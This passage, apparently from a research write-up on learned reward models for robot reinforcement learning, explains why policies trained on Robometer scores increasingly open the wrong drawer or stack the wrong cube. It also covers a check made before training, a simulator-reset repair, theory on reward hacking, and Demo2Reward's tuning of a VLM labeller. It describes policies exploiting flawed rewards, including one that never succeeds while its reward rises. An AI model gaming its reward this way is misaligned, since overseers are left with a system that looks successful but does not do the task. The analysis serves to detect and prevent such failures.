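Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. When training began from a second starting policy, wrong-object failures outscored successes more often than not. Across all attempts collected before and during that training, the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures was 0.372, but the overall AUROC was 0.813.

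To diagnose Robometer's error, Luo and colleagues scored the same frames again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored close to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. The score therefore depends on whether the robot opened a drawer, but not on whether it opened the correct one. Robometer's training data pair videos of different tasks, but a model can separate a drawer task from a cup task without distinguishing one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

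### Why both outcomes grow

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures. The average over all attempts was 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for ordinary failures. Training on these scores would probably favour both successes and wrong-object failures strongly over ordinary failures, with only a slight preference for successes.

The effect follows from a standard model of training, in which the policy maximises its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from where it started. Let p₀ be the probability of an attempt under the starting policy, p its probability after training, and r its reward:

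maximise Σ p · r − (1/k) · Σ p · log(p / p₀)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the old one, and k sets how strongly training pursues reward. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one attempt to another gains nothing. This requires r − (1/k) · log(p / p₀) to be the same for every attempt, which gives

p = p₀ · exp(k · r) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training therefore keeps the starting policy's attempts but reweights them exponentially by their reward. For small k, exp(k · r) is close to 1 + k · r. Adding up all attempts with the same outcome then gives

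new share ≈ old share · [1 + k · (mean reward of the outcome − mean reward of all attempts)]

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for chatbots that learn to agree with users' false beliefs.

The next table applies the exponential formula to the drawer task. For simplicity, it gives every attempt the mean score for its outcome.

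| Outcome | Mean score | Before training | k = 1 | k = 2 | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 23.1% | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 18.4% | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.7% | 58.5% | 47.4% | 47.6% |

Luo and colleagues used the individual scores in the calculation and chose k to match the rise in reward from training. The calculation predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, including three repeats, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2. An exact match would be surprising, because the formula can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas training also produces new ones.

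As k grows, the highest-scoring attempts matter more than the averages. If wrong-object failures have the top scores, they start to displace successes as well. This happened when Luo and colleagues froze the policy's network and trained only the choice of which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed into it. In one run trained on Robometer's scores, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Training on true completion instead produced 54 successes. Tracking the success rate would have revealed this failure, but not the milder one in the main experiment.

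### Two cubes and one block

On the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer can replace any other outcome. The second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. Here the starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so a wrong stack replaced a correct one, and the relevant comparison is between the mean scores of wrong and correct stacks.

| Position of the red cube | Decoy | Mean score, correct stacks | Mean score, wrong stacks | Mean score, all attempts | Wrong stacks before and after training |
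|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 18% → 0% |

When the decoy was near-red, Robometer scored a stack higher if the cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted for three placements that wrong stacks would increase only where the decoy was always near-red and in the second position, and all three predictions held. The success rate reached 88% and 84% in the two placements where wrong stacks did not increase. A reward for true success eliminated wrong stacks even when the decoy was always near-red and in the second position.

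Using the rule requires knowing which behaviours compete. If wrong stacks had been compared with all attempts, as wrong-object failures were on the drawer task, the rule would have predicted more wrong stacks in all three placements and been wrong about two. If wrong-object failures on the drawer task had been compared with successes, the rule would have missed the increase in those failures.

The same reward model taught the right behaviour in two placements and the wrong one in the third, and nobody could have predicted this from a single accuracy figure. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives another reason to test a reward model together with the policy it will train. It proves that learning is slow when a reward model gives the starting policy's outputs nearly equal rewards, even if it ranks them accurately, so a reward model that works well for one policy can work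 poorly for another.

### Checking before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check. An engineer collects one batch of attempts from the starting policy, sorts them into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and scores them with the reward model. If wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The check used between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

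Luo and colleagues tried the check in nine studies, and it was right in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training. The studies cover only two tasks and several share a starting policy, so they are not nine independent tests. On video from the real robot, Robometer's mean score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall, so the check would have given a warning there too.

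The check can find a failure only if someone has labelled that kind of failure and the starting policy already produces it. If the check gives a warning, training more gently does not solve the problem. Wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, so stopping early only limits their number.

### Putting the other drawers back

The repair removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, a program restores the simulator to its state at each of the eight frames and moves every object the instruction doesn't name back to its original position. It then renders the frames again, and Robometer scores the new images. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer where it started.

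On the starting policy's drawer attempts, this lowered the mean score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The mean score for successes stayed at 0.61. Training on the re-rendered scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on true completion produced. Wrong stacks disappeared in the stacking placement where they had reached 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the wrong-object rate was 10.8%.

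Luo and colleagues also rendered the images again without moving anything back, and wrong stacks increased as before, so the reset accounts for the improvement. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. It failed on the drawer task because the starting policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training under that rule reduced successes from 88 to 25.

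The repair requires a simulator that can restore every object. It would also hide real damage, since a glass the robot knocked over would be upright again in the scored images. And some tasks require moving an object the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box in front of the drawer.

### Small errors and bad policies

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), which Luo and colleagues cite, proves a more general result: a reward model with a low average error can still produce a policy far worse than the best one. If every action in every situation has some chance of appearing in the data, a sufficiently small average error does guarantee a good policy. The rarer some behaviour is in the data, the smaller that error must be, and for any fixed error, however small, some data distributions allow a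 bad policy. Similar problems can arise even with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

For example, suppose one recorded step in 1,000 shows the robot opening the wrong drawer. A reward model that gives those steps a 1 instead of a 0, and scores every other step correctly, has an average error of 0.001. But a policy that always opens the wrong drawer would earn the full reward from this model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy trained with it, instead of by its average error on the original data.

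Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove a more hopeful result in *Correlated Proxies*. If a reward correlates with the true one on the starting policy's behaviour, optimising it with a suitable penalty for departing from that behaviour guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward. A stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. They recommend penalising changes in the situations the agent reaches, not just in the actions it chooses.

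That guarantee depends on what the true reward includes. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking only if the policy ends up with less true reward than it started with. If the true reward counts only successes, the drawer policy isn't reward hacking, because it improved by 10.2 points. But if the true reward subtracts as much for opening the wrong drawer as it adds for a success, the policy lost 0.7 points overall.

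### Demo2Reward: a robot that never succeeded

The drawer policy did succeed more often, but a policy described in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) never completed its task. The policy controlled a simulated arm that had to place a nut on a peg, and its only reward was a VLM's yes-or-no judgement at every step. The reward it collected still rose during training.

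Gumbsch and colleagues attribute this to frequent false positives, in which the labeller, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, judged the task complete too early. On clips from three expert demonstrations, the labeller judged the task complete in only 5.3% of the clips where it was unfinished, so a test on demonstrations would have made the problem look small. But it also judged the task complete in just 0.6% of the clips where it was finished. If finishing the task almost never earns a reward, the agent can learn to reproduce unfinished scenes that are rewarded.

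Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites its instruction before training. Each demonstration provides many clips, all starting at the beginning and ending at different moments, and a person marks when the task is complete. A second VLM sees some of the labeller's mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The system keeps it if it improves

objective = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 · share of finished clips accepted

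and repeats this 100 times. The small weight on the second term puts the emphasis on removing false positives. It also makes a useless instruction look almost perfect, since rejecting every clip gives an objective of 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran the search ten times per task and kept the best result.

| Task | False positives before and after | Finished clips accepted before and after |
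|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

The zeros are optimistic because they come from the same demonstrations that the search used. Some of the instructions also contain odd conditions. Two of the three for closing a box require the robot to have lifted the box off the table, which isn't part of the task. Even so, policies trained with different tuned instructions reached similar success rates, and tuning improved results on most of the simulated tasks. On a real arm putting a lid on a pot, the tuned labeller worked about as well as a hand-written success test. After around 100 attempts, the success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

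Demo2Reward would not necessarily prevent the drawer failure. Its failure examples are all expert demonstrations cut short, so they never show an expert opening the upper drawer instead of the middle one. The search would need clips of that mistake to learn to reject it.

### The same reweighting offline

All the policies in these comparisons learned by acting in their environments. A similar effect is plausible in offline training, but this is an inference from the mathematics and one small piece of evidence.

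IQL ends with an imitation step, of the kind proposed in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), that weights each recorded action by exp(β(Q − V)). V is the same for every action in a given situation, so it cancels out of their relative weights, and β has the same role as k. Suppose the recordings were the drawer policy's original attempts, a single early action decided which drawer the robot opened, and Q equalled the mean score of the outcome. At β = 3, the share of successes would rise from 17% to 36%, and the share of wrong-object failures would rise from 14% to 27%.

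The small piece of evidence comes from preparing the second starting policy, which included a short offline update on recorded attempts weighted by Robometer's scores. In a test of this stage, wrong-object failures rose from 1 to 7 out of 32. If the attempts were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 20. The offline experiment in *Robometer*, which used IQL, reported only success rates, so it would not have revealed a similar increase.

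Some features of offline training limit the effect. The recordings stay fixed, so the agent can't find new ways of opening the wrong drawer and then learn from them over 40 rounds. IQL also compares actions only within the same situation, so it would not compare the two drawers directly if the robot in the recordings always approached them from different positions. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) describes other offline methods that maximise Q directly while staying close to the recorded behaviour. These might move further than IQL towards whatever scores highest.

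The mix of tasks in the data could make the problem worse. Recordings pooled from many chores may include hundreds that show the upper drawer being opened competently, because that was the instruction at the time. If a reward model can't distinguish the drawers, it will score all of these recordings highly for the middle-drawer task. As with the trip to the balcony, the pessimism of offline RL would not help.

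The check is easier offline, because the attempts already exist and a person can sort a few hundred of them from video. Ordinary camera footage can't be re-rendered, but the sorted recordings could train a classifier to use as the reward instead. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier of this kind on 384 drawer attempts, with outcome labels from the simulator. In live training from the second starting policy, using it as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures.
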